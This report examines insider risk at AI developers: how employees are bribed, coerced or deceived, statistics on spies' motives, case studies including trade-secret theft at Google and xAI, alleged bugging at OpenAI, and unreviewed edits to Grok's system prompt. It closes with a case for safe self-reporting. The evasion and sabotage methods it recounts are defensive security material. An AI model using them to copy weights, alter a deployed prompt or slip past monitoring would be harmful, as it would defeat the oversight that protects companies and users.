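# Compromised Employees in AI Companies: Safe Reporting, HR Response and Engineering Safeguards

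## Who counts as a compromised employee, and how does someone become one?

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to trust staff with the models and systems they most need to protect. Researchers train the models, administrators run the machines that store them, and safety testers work with versions that the public never sees. Rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services also want access. They can try to break in over the network, or they can bribe, frighten, befriend or trick someone who already has access to get that person's help. Security specialists call the second danger insider risk, and the work of reducing it personnel security. Most of what they know comes from cases of spying in government and crime in ordinary businesses, because AI companies are young and few public cases involve them.

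An *insider* is a person with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information who uses it, or could use it, to cause harm. Some official definitions are narrower. *Reducing Insider Risk*, guidance from Britain's former Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. The US Defense Department also counts people who cause harm unwittingly, and Shaw and Sellers's *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, uses the Department's definition. The wider definition suits AI companies better because an engineer who falls for a fake login page can let someone steal a model, which can do as much damage as selling it.

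A *compromised employee* is an employee whom an outside party can steer through money, blackmail, threats, loyalty or deception. A *compromised account* is an employee's login or device that an outsider controls without the employee's consent. The two can look identical in a server log, but they need different remedies. Changing the password ends an outsider's control of an account, but a bribed employee will use the new password. An *approach* is an outsider's attempt to recruit, bribe, befriend or pressure an employee to gain access, and most approaches look harmless at first. For example, in *Economic Espionage*, a behavioural study by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, researchers sent employees three messages from a fake recruiter, each pushing a little further than the last. They modelled the messages on ones that foreign adversaries had really used.

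Insiders who cause harm differ in what they know and in who is behind them. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, treat these as separate scales called intentionality and external influence. A malicious employee does harm on purpose, either alone or for someone else's money. A coerced employee also knows what they are doing, but would not do it without the threat. A deceived employee helps an outsider without realising it, while a careless employee breaks a rule out of haste or ignorance, with no outsider involved. "Compromised" therefore covers employees who are bribed, coerced or deceived, but not those who steal alone or are merely careless. These categories can overlap, since an employee may knowingly sell secrets but be deceived about who is buying them.

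### What an insider at an AI company can reach

The most valuable single item is the set of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. *Algorithmic insights*, the methods and know-how a company uses to train better models, are harder to define. They are found in code, documents and people's heads, so an employee can reveal them in conversation without copying a file.

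Companies divide up access differently, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Asset | What an outsider gains | Jobs that usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model, free of the company's monitoring | Training researchers, engineers who run the model for customers, storage and cloud administrators |
| Algorithmic insights | A shortcut to a rival model | Researchers, research managers, anyone who reads the internal documents |
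| Training code and data | The means to repeat the training, or to alter it secretly | Researchers, data engineers, some outside contractors |
| Internal models with reduced safeguards | Help with tasks that the public version refuses | Safety testers, researchers, staff with early access |
| Computing clusters | Free computing power, and a place close to the weights | Cluster engineers, data-centre technicians |
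| Executives' conversations | Plans, deals and release dates, and secrets for later blackmail | Assistants, IT administrators, security staff |

An employee's seniority doesn't determine what they can access. A chief executive may have no permission to copy model weights, while a storage administrator unknown outside the company may need that permission every week. An outsider who wants a model therefore has good reason to try to recruit the administrator.

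### The routes to compromise

Intelligence officers often group the motives they exploit under the acronym MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list is useful but crude, with no obvious place for love, grievance or deception.

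In its simplest form, bribery is payment for access that the employee already has. Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had paid support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. The agents needed to see these records to do their jobs, so the criminals did not need to recruit an engineer. By Coinbase's count, the theft affected 69,461 people, under 1% of the customers who trade in a given month. The criminals got names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords. They wanted the details so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests, and told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it expected costs of $180 million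 to $400 million. Its monitoring had caught some of the agents in earlier months, and it had dismissed them, but too late to get the data back.

Recruiting someone with a career to lose usually takes longer. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a study for the US Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), describes the case of Gregg Bergersen, a weapons-policy analyst at the Pentagon. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was working for a contact in the Chinese government. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there, and talked of a consulting firm in Taiwan that would need a partner like him. Then Kuo asked for documents, first open ones, then restricted ones and finally classified ones. A hidden FBI camera recorded Kuo tucking folded banknotes into Bergersen's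 shirt pocket while Bergersen worried aloud about going to jail. Bergersen knew he was committing a crime, but he believed the information was going to Taiwan. Recruiters call this kind of deception a false flag. A court sentenced him to 57 months in prison.

The small favours at the start were meant to make later requests harder to refuse. Herbig cites work that applies the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle of reciprocation to recruitment. According to this principle, a person who has accepted a favour feels bound to return one, and a recruiter can gradually make the exchanges larger. By the time the request is plainly criminal, the employee has already given away something that would be awkward to explain.

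Good pay gives less protection against compromise than it seems to. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, began because he wanted $50,000 to clear his debts. He later said the money had mattered because it meant he was not a failure. A well-paid AI researcher can also be in debt, for example from gambling, or work alongside colleagues whose shares made them far richer.

An outsider may also blackmail an employee, by learning of an offence, an affair or a lie on an immigration form and offering silence in return for access. During the Cold War, the classic secret was homosexuality. Employees were also pressured through threats to relatives in Eastern Europe, whom communist governments could reach at will. Herbig reports that both kinds of pressure largely lost their force from the 1990s, when the Iron Curtain had gone and American attitudes to homosexuality were changing.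 Threats to relatives can still work wherever a government can arrest an employee's parents or take away a brother's job. The employee need not have done anything wrong, so a clean background check doesn't rule out this risk.

Other people need no pressure because they want to help. Herbig defines *divided loyalties* as putting another country or cause before the United States. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades and took no money. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave Israel roughly 150 classified documents and told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming America. Place of birth is a poor predictor of divided loyalties. Of the 30 people in Herbig's most recent group with divided loyalties among their motives, 17 were naturalised citizens and 13 were born in the United States. At an AI company, the cause might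 be a nation or the belief that no single firm should own such a powerful model.

A romantic partner can exploit the same wish to be useful. Donald Keyser, one of Herbig's cases, believed he was helping his lover with her graduate research, but she was a foreign intelligence agent. Herbig classes such cases as *ingratiation*, the effort to win or keep another person's favour, sexual or otherwise. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, wrote to his handlers like a neglected partner, complaining about their silence.

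A rival's job offer is the hardest approach to tell apart from ordinary recruiting, because AI companies routinely poach one another's staff and the law mostly allows it. The offer becomes a concern when the interviewer asks exactly how the candidate's current employer fixed a training problem, or when the offer depends on what the candidate brings from that employer. Bergersen's imaginary partnership in Taiwan is an example of this kind of approach as well as of bribery.

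An employee with a grievance may approach an outsider rather than be approached by one. Herbig describes disgruntlement as a feeling of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about treatment at work, and finds it more often mixed with other motives than alone. An engineer who needs money is easier to recruit if they have also been passed over for promotion.

The last route is to get hired with the intention of committing an insider act, so nobody has to persuade an existing employee. CPNI (2021) lists people who try this alongside existing staff whom a third party coerces or recruits, staff who act on their own initiative, and former staff. Remote hiring has made it easier to plant someone. US prosecutors have brought several cases against people who helped North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities. Strictly speaking, such a worker is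 an outsider's agent from the first day and was never compromised, but they still have a company laptop and login.

### The critical path

None of these routes explains why one employee gives in while a colleague with the same debts and access does not. Shaw and Sellers offer the best-known explanation. They reviewed past cases and arranged their findings into a sequence of four elements: personal predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and problematic organisational responses. Risk grows as these elements accumulate, roughly in that order, and good management can stop the progression at any point before the hostile act.

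One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave a huge store of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. The predisposition was social, as Manning had ties to hacking groups before joining the army. The stressors were a history of personal and professional strain, with new problems shortly before the leak. The concerning behaviour was public, since Manning had posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility. The fourth element was the army's response. Shaw and Sellers judge that it did nothing because it took too little interest in how disgruntled Manning had become, or made too few inquiries into worrying conduct. Some of the preparation was also visible to outsiders, since Manning offered the material to two news organisations and was in touch with hackers who knew of the plan.

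Nobody recruited Manning, but a recruiter could use the same sequence to find people to approach. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge this use, and they wrote for intelligence officers who recruit insiders in foreign institutions as well as for counterintelligence staff. Someone halfway down the path, with debts, a dying parent and a bad performance review, is a promising target.

Figures from earlier research support each step. Of 24 convicted American spies in a 2010 study, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. In another set of cases, 78% of the insiders had been through at least one bad event at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% before they handed over protected information. About 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for problems ranging from lateness to security violations. Dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage of critical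 infrastructure systems. One chief information officer, fired for monitoring executives' messages, attacked his former company's network years later and blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

Employers control only the fourth element. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which succeeded CPNI in 2023, found in its own collection of cases that one part of an organisation often knew about troubling behaviour and did not tell the others. This let some insiders start their activity and others continue for longer.

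The critical path is a convincing description of how cases unfold, but it is much weaker as a way of predicting who will offend, because its figures come from offenders and lack a comparison with similar people who did not offend. Over a few years nearly everyone has a bad review or a quarrel with a manager, so 92% may be no higher than the rate among honest staff. Shaw and Sellers accept that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act. Yet they also write that "Normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", which their evidence cannot establish and which is hard to reconcile with two of the routes above. An engineer whose mother is being held by a foreign security service is under the same pressure however well-adjusted they are.

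### How common each route is

People seldom join an organisation in order to betray it. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, a British police-science article, cites a 2013 study in which deliberate infiltration made up 6% of incidents. This is apparently CPNI's Insider Data Collection Study, which reviewed insider acts from Britain and abroad. Martin and Mercer likewise say that most known insiders turned after joining. The 6% figure predates the boom in remote work, so it is probably too low for a technology company that hires over video calls today.

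How many of the rest were recruited or induced by outsiders depends heavily on whom one counts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%), and competitors 29. Recruits make up a larger share of spies. Among the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 40% were recruits and 60% were volunteers. Foreign intelligence services had brought in 60% of the recruits, and family and friends the other 40%.

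Herbig's study is the fullest source on motive. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. Most were convicts, though Herbig also included some who defected, died or struck a deal before a verdict. Her team worked from press reports, books and other open sources, and coders decided which motive was the main one, a judgement that she herself calls subjective. For the 67 people who began in 1990 or later, the counts are as follows:

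| Motive | People for whom it was the main motive | People who had it among their motives |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation | 7 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 1 | 18 |
| Thrills | 0 | 5 |
| Coercion | 0 | 2 |

The 28% for money in Herbig's summary is money's share of all the motives that the coders recorded for this group. Counted by person, 37 of the 67 (55%) had money among their reasons, and it was the main one for 37%. Divided loyalties were the main motive for 35%, compared with 22% in the group that began before 1980. Part of that rise comes from how cases were defined, since the later ones include more leaks, export offences and undeclared work for foreign governments. Very few people got rich, and 68% of the recent group received no payment, in many cases because the authorities stopped them first or because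 they never asked for any.

Coercion was the main motive for 5 of the 68 people who began before 1980, and for nobody who began later. The reported frequency of grievance depends heavily on how researchers code the cases. Disgruntlement was among the motives of 30% of Herbig's recent group, while only 4.6% of insiders in the Carnegie Mellon data showed signs of it. Most of that gap probably arose because one team searched biographies for resentment and the other recorded it only when a case file mentioned it.

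All these collections contain only insiders who were discovered, and no coding can correct that bias. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), for example, studied 83 people who took protected material from the US defence world, all of them convicted. Kadish stopped passing documents in 1985, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2008, so a list of convicted insiders compiled between those dates would have missed him. The collections also leave out employees who turned an approach down, so nobody can work out from these data how often bribery or blackmail succeeds. How common a route is also doesn't show how dangerous it is. Martin and Mercer think that the most harmful insiders are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs, and these people also have the most professional help in staying hidden.

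This evidence also applies only loosely to AI companies. In Herbig's recent group, 78% committed classic espionage, which means passing protected national security information to a foreign government. Her database includes only American citizens, so it omits Yu Xin Kang, the Chinese national who carried Kuo's documents to Beijing. AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, and many have parents and siblings in countries where the state can put pressure on them. The near-absence of coercion among American spies since 1980 is therefore very little help in estimating how often someone tries to coerce these researchers.

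## What have insiders at AI companies done so far?

Seven cases, six at companies that build AI models and one at Twitter, show what insiders have done with their access. Juries have convicted people in two of them. Information about the other five comes mainly from employers, prosecutors or journalists, and some of their claims may not be proved at trial.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where it trains AI models such as Gemini. He wrote code that helped graphics processors do machine learning efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's chips, its servers and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), only staff whose work involved these subjects could open the most sensitive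 documents. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that his lawyers told the jury a great many employees and contractors could open much of the material. Both could be true, because many people at Google have jobs that involve its data centres.

According to The Wire China, which followed the trial, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 of those notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He continued until 2 May 2023. Google logged such uploads and monitored data leaving its network, but prosecutors said that copying the material into Notes first helped him avoid immediate detection.

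The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the number of files at more than 500, and the later indictment put it at more than 1,000. By the trial, the total was over 14,000 pages, and the government said 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. These described chips, servers and cluster software, and none of the seven categories of trade secret covered model weights.

Ding was looking for a better job when he began uploading files in May 2022. A recruiter in China had been introducing him to companies since 2021, mostly without success. That May, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. In June, Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. In August, Yuan asked whether Ding knew Google's internal library and would tell Rongshu's software team about it. Ding said he preferred to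 wait until he was back in China. He added that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was after they left the job. The job offer was turning into a request for inside information, though Ding had already been uploading files for about three months when Yuan asked about the library.

From late October 2022 to late March 2023, Ding was in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf while still employed by Google. He then left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. To get into a start-up programme, he listed a Google vice-president as a referee, with an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created himself. In November 2023, on stage in Beijing, he offered investors a copy of Google's computing platform, upgraded and adapted to Chinese conditions.

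Google first noticed a much smaller upload, of 66 more files, which Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023 while he was again in China. Some contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, interviewed him by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning where Ding was, and Fuller later testified that the room had been very dark. Ding said he had no other job and signed an affidavit saying he had deleted every confidential file. Fuller closed the case. On 4, 6 and 8 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the office in California to make it look as if he were there.

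The affidavit offered little assurance that Ding had given up the stolen files. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so the download came after he had sworn that he no longer had the files. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

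On 29 December, Google received a tip about the Beijing pitch. It suspended his access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity logs, which had recorded the whole year of uploads. The first upload had taken place nineteen months earlier. Investigators discovered the badge scans the same day by watching footage from the building's entrance.

A San Francisco jury found Ding guilty in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them while knowing or intending that a foreign government will benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, or known that he would, when he took the files. The timing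 weakened the prosecution's case, because Ding's application to a state talent programme and his slides about national AI policy date from the last weeks of 2023, more than six months after the uploads for which the jury convicted him.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, with two years of supervised release. The sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months for his case, though each trade-secret count carried up to ten years. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria as calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a fine, which Mint reports as $25,000 but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500. He is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned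 his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. They proved that he took his employer's secrets while preparing to leave, but nobody has proved that a government directed him.

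### Xuechen Li and the move from xAI to OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accuses one of its early engineers of something similar, on a much shorter timescale. Xuechen Li helped to develop and train Grok, the company's chatbot, and that work gave him access to its confidential material. In a suit filed in a California federal court in August 2025, xAI alleges that he copied company files to a personal system in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of his xAI shares. He resigned within days of the copying.

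xAI says it found the copying in its security logs about two weeks after Li left. It says that he admitted taking files and trying to conceal it, at a meeting with his lawyers present, and that it later found material on his devices he had not mentioned. In September 2025, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI and ordered him to hand over devices and accounts for inspection.

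That order was a precaution and did not decide whether the files were trade secrets or whether anyone at OpenAI ever saw them. xAI also sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to poach xAI's staff and take its secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had induced former xAI employees to steal secrets, or that those employees had used stolen secrets after moving to OpenAI.

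### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The newest case concerns the alleged bugging of office conversations, which outsiders can want as much as files. Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent resident of the United States, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he received a salary of $385,000 a year and a $2.2 million share grant. He could move freely around the office and use an internal AI tool that answered questions about rooms and calendars. He was not authorised to attend meetings in one executive conference room, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the criminal complaint.

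Prosecutors allege that he secretly recorded those meetings. They say that between 17 August and 16 September 2026 he asked the internal tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room would host that day. He also allegedly used his wife's chatbot account to learn how to build a recorder that would start when it detected speech and encrypt its recordings. Prosecutors say that on 28 September he plugged such a device, wrapped in toilet paper, into the back of a television in the executive room, and that he had altered it so no data would pass between it and the television.

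OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, after it had been in the television for two days, but prosecutors later said that the recording had gone on for longer. They reported hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens from meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Financial Times*, puts the total at more than 160 hours over three weeks and says the files include a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. If that is right, the recording went undetected for weeks, even though staff found this device within two days.

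A routine check of the room turned up the recorder. The company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building, and security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder. OpenAI also said it used its own AI models to identify the device and the employee who had planted it, according to Dnews' *Υπάλληλος της ΑΙ κατηγορείται ότι «φύτεψε» συσκευή καταγραφής σε αίθουσα συνεδριάσεων*, which relays the BBC. The company reported no sign that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

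The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh with his wife and baby on one-way tickets. OpenAI dismissed him. He faces one count of intercepting or trying to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

Whether Alfozan was recording, and for whom, remains in dispute. Prosecutors say he exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to come home and join a national AI project. He allegedly agreed but wanted to stay until his shares vested. Prosecutors also cite his contacts in August and September with the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, and his searches for internal messages about the ministry's visit to OpenAI on 9 September. According to CBS News, they allege that a Saudi military official paid for the flight Alfozan's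 wife and son took the day after the arrest.

Alfozan's lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intention. In their motion for his release, they wrote that the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the motion wrongly presumed their investigation was complete, and that many of the recordings concerned what might be trade secrets. *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that relays CNBC's reporting, covers both the motion and the reply.

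On 24 November, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

The judge's remark fits the charge. Companies and governments everywhere recruit the way a relative of the king does when asking a gifted compatriot to work in their home country. The messages would mean something quite different if one of them had asked for a recording, or if a recording had gone to Riyadh, but prosecutors have publicly claimed neither. The alleged bugging would be a crime even if Alfozan was the only person who listened.

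### The two Twitter employees

American prosecutors have proved in one case that Saudi officials recruited inside a San Francisco technology company. The case shows how such recruitment can work, though it is not evidence of Alfozan's guilt. In 2014 and 2015, a Saudi official close to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, cultivated two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo handled relations with prominent users in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running. Both could look up private account details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, which could be used to identify and imprison anonymous critics of the Saudi government.

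Abouammo received a luxury watch and $300,000. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. He has since appealed one count, for falsifying records, to the Supreme Court.

Alzabarah's part was larger, according to the criminal complaint. He allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. Twitter became suspicious only after Western intelligence officials warned it about him, the *New York Times* reported in 2018. When managers confronted him on 2 December 2015, he said he had looked at the data out of curiosity. They took his laptop, placed him on leave and had him escorted out. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. American prosecutors charged him in 2019, but he has never stood trial, so the allegations are unproven.

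Twitter had shut him out of its systems, which protected its users from further searches. But it could not stop him boarding a plane, and he realized from the interview that it was time to leave. Google made a different mistake with Ding by questioning him and then leaving his access in place for another three weeks. OpenAI avoided both mistakes in Alfozan's case. It watched the room, told the FBI and let agents make the arrest. That worked, but it depended on the security team already having a recorder and on the suspect coming back to look for it.

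### Secret changes at ByteDance and xAI

An insider can also do harm by changing a system without stealing anything. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, says that an intern wrote and altered code in June and July 2024 to disrupt his colleagues' training runs. He belonged to a research team in its commercial technology division and could run code on the team's shared computers. According to the company, he was unhappy with how the team divided up its resources. Training runs often fail because of bugs or faulty chips, which makes sabotage harder to recognize.

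ByteDance dismissed him in August and told his university. The public heard about it in October, when rumours spread on Chinese social media that he had ruined the work of 8,000 chips at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The company called those figures a gross exaggeration and said the sabotage had not affected its commercial products or main large models. A month later it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The scale of the damage remains uncertain because ByteDance is the main source for it and has reasons to understate the harm to customers and overstate it in court.

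xAI's two incidents were simpler and far more visible. Both concerned Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before it reads a user's message. Anyone with permission to edit that text can change what millions of people are told, without touching the model's weights.

In February 2025, users got Grok to show its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee who had come from OpenAI thought the line would help and added it without asking anyone. xAI removed the line.

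On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day, bypassing its review process. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so bizarre. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks so that no employee could edit them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

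xAI did not name the person responsible in either incident or report any punishment. For the May change it gave no motive, so it is impossible to tell from outside whether an employee acted from conviction, as a prank or on somebody else's instructions. The speed of discovery is also a poor guide to how a more careful insider would fare. A change that made Grok slightly kinder to one company's products, say, might have lasted for months.

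### Claude Mythos Preview and the contractor's access

Staff at a supplier can give outsiders access that the AI company believes it has blocked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company offered it only to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders, who met in a private online chat, had been using the model since the day it was announced.

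One of them worked for a contractor of Anthropic and had legitimate access to some of its systems. The group used that access and guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to try out the model and had not used it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating, that the access had come through a supplier's environment, and that it had found no sign of any effect on its own systems.

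The outsiders could use the model but did not get a copy of it, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route. The contractor's employee still counts as an insider, which makes the case similar to the Coinbase theft, although Bloomberg described no bribe here. Information about what the group did with the model over those two weeks comes mostly from the group itself.

### What the cases have in common

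Most of these people used permissions that came with their jobs. Ding read documents that Google let him read. The ByteDance intern could run code on a shared cluster because interns needed to, and Alzabarah could see account details because engineers could. Alfozan, if the charge is true, needed little more than a badge, a calendar and a USB port. The change to Grok in May 2025 is a partial exception, because xAI had a review process that someone evaded. A system that checks only whether a person has permission would have allowed nearly all of the other actions.

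Companies tended to discover incidents late, and often through outsiders. A tip exposed Ding, intelligence officials warned Twitter, Grok's users found the altered prompts, and a news report drew attention to the Mythos group. Computer monitoring did raise the alarm at Google in December 2023 and, according to xAI, at that company too. But when Fuller interviewed Ding, Google already had the logs of his earlier uploads. It searched them only after the tip, so more logging would not have helped.

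The public cases probably make companies look worse at detecting insiders than they are. When monitoring catches someone early, the company can dismiss them quietly, as Coinbase at first did with some of its bribed agents, and the case often never reaches a court or the press. The public cases also leave out thieves who were never detected, and there is no way to tell whether they outnumber the insiders who were quietly dismissed.

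The cases are an even weaker guide to coercion. Of everyone described here, only Abouammo has been shown in court to have worked for a foreign power, and he did it for money. No public case establishes that an employee was blackmailed into stealing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, and in none of these seven has anyone shown that an insider took such a model's weights. That is some reason to doubt that such blackmail happens often, but not a strong one, because a blackmailed employee has good reason to keep quiet and so, for a while, does the employer. There is better evidence for the more ordinary danger that an employee who is about to leave will take the company's work along.

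| Case | Access held | Time before discovery | How it came to light | Latest known outcome | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google: copied documents on chips and clusters | Internal documents for his job | 19 months | A tip about his Beijing pitch, after an earlier alert led nowhere | Trade-secret convictions; a year in prison less one day; appeal under way | That he passed the files on, or meant to help the Chinese state |
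| Li, xAI: alleged copying of files | Confidential material on Grok | About two weeks | xAI's security logs | Temporary court order, September 2025 | That the files were trade secrets, or that OpenAI saw them |
| Alfozan, OpenAI: alleged recording of meetings | Office, internal AI tool | About three weeks | Routine check of the room | Not guilty plea; release on bond ordered; trial due 20 January 2027 | The charge itself, and any work for Saudi Arabia |
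| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter: users' private data | Account records | Months | Warning from intelligence officials | Abouammo: 42 months in prison; Alzabarah: in Saudi Arabia when charged | The allegations against Alzabarah |
| Intern, ByteDance: alleged sabotage of training | Shared computing cluster | Up to two months | Not made public | Dismissal; civil suit for 8 million yuan | The scale of the damage |
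| Unnamed staff, xAI: changes to Grok's prompt | Editing of the system prompt | Hours, for the May change | Users saw the instructions or the odd replies | Changes reversed; new checks promised | Who made the May change, and why |
| Contractor's employee, Anthropic: outsiders' use of Mythos Preview | A supplier's environment | About two weeks | Bloomberg's report | Investigation by Anthropic | What the group did with the model |

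## Why let employees report their own crimes without automatic punishment?

An employee can defeat most blackmailers by telling the company the secret first. Few employees would admit to a crime, because they expect to lose their job if they do. Blackmail depends on that fear, and a company can reduce it by not automatically punishing people who come forward.

A *self-report* is an employee's disclosure to the employer of their own offence, mistake, vulnerability or contact with a suspicious outsider. Under a safe-reporting rule, the company promises not to fire employees automatically for what they self-report. This promise is narrower than an amnesty, because the company can still demand its money back, move the employee to other work, or exclude some offences, such as violence against colleagues.

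### How much a blackmailer can demand

A blackmailer's silence is worth no more to the victim than the loss it prevents. Suppose an engineer has secretly used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and an outsider finds out. If the company learns of the offence, the engineer will lose the job and any unvested shares (shares promised but not yet handed over), together worth $2 million in this invented example. If the company treats people who confess exactly like people it catches, the engineer would lose the same $2 million by confessing. The outsider can then demand anything the engineer would find less painful than that loss, including a copy of an AI model.

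Now suppose a safe-reporting rule cuts the cost of confessing to $100,000, in repayments and a lost bonus. An engineer who faces a demand that would cost them $300,000 would lose less by confessing to the security team. The most the outsider can extract has fallen by 95%, from $2 million to $100,000, even though exposure would still cost the engineer $2 million. In general, an outsider who threatens to tell the company can extract no more than the cost of exposure or the cost of confessing, whichever is smaller.

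The outsider can also threaten to tell other people. Say the engineer would lose a further $500,000, in money or its equivalent in misery, if the police or the family found out:

| Threat | Hold without the rule | Hold with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| To tell the company | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| To tell the police or the family | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Both | $2,500,000 | $600,000 |

The second row doesn't change because a company can't make promises for a prosecutor or a spouse. If an engineer's visa depends on the job, keeping the job helps protect the visa, but the company can't stop the government from acting on a conviction or a lie on a form. Confessing can even make these losses happen sooner if the company reports the confession to the police, so employees need to know before they speak what the company will pass on.

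Confessing a crime doesn't end threats against an engineer's relatives, because those threats don't depend on a secret. In these cases, reporting at most lets the company withdraw the access that made the engineer a target.

A hold of $100,000 is also enough to get the small favours that recruiters ask for first. An engineer might hand over a list of colleagues' names rather than lose a bonus. Having done so is a second secret, and if the rule covers only the original offence, the outsider's hold returns to $2 million. The rule therefore also has to cover what an employee did under pressure, at least if they report it within days.

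### Would cheap confessions encourage crime?

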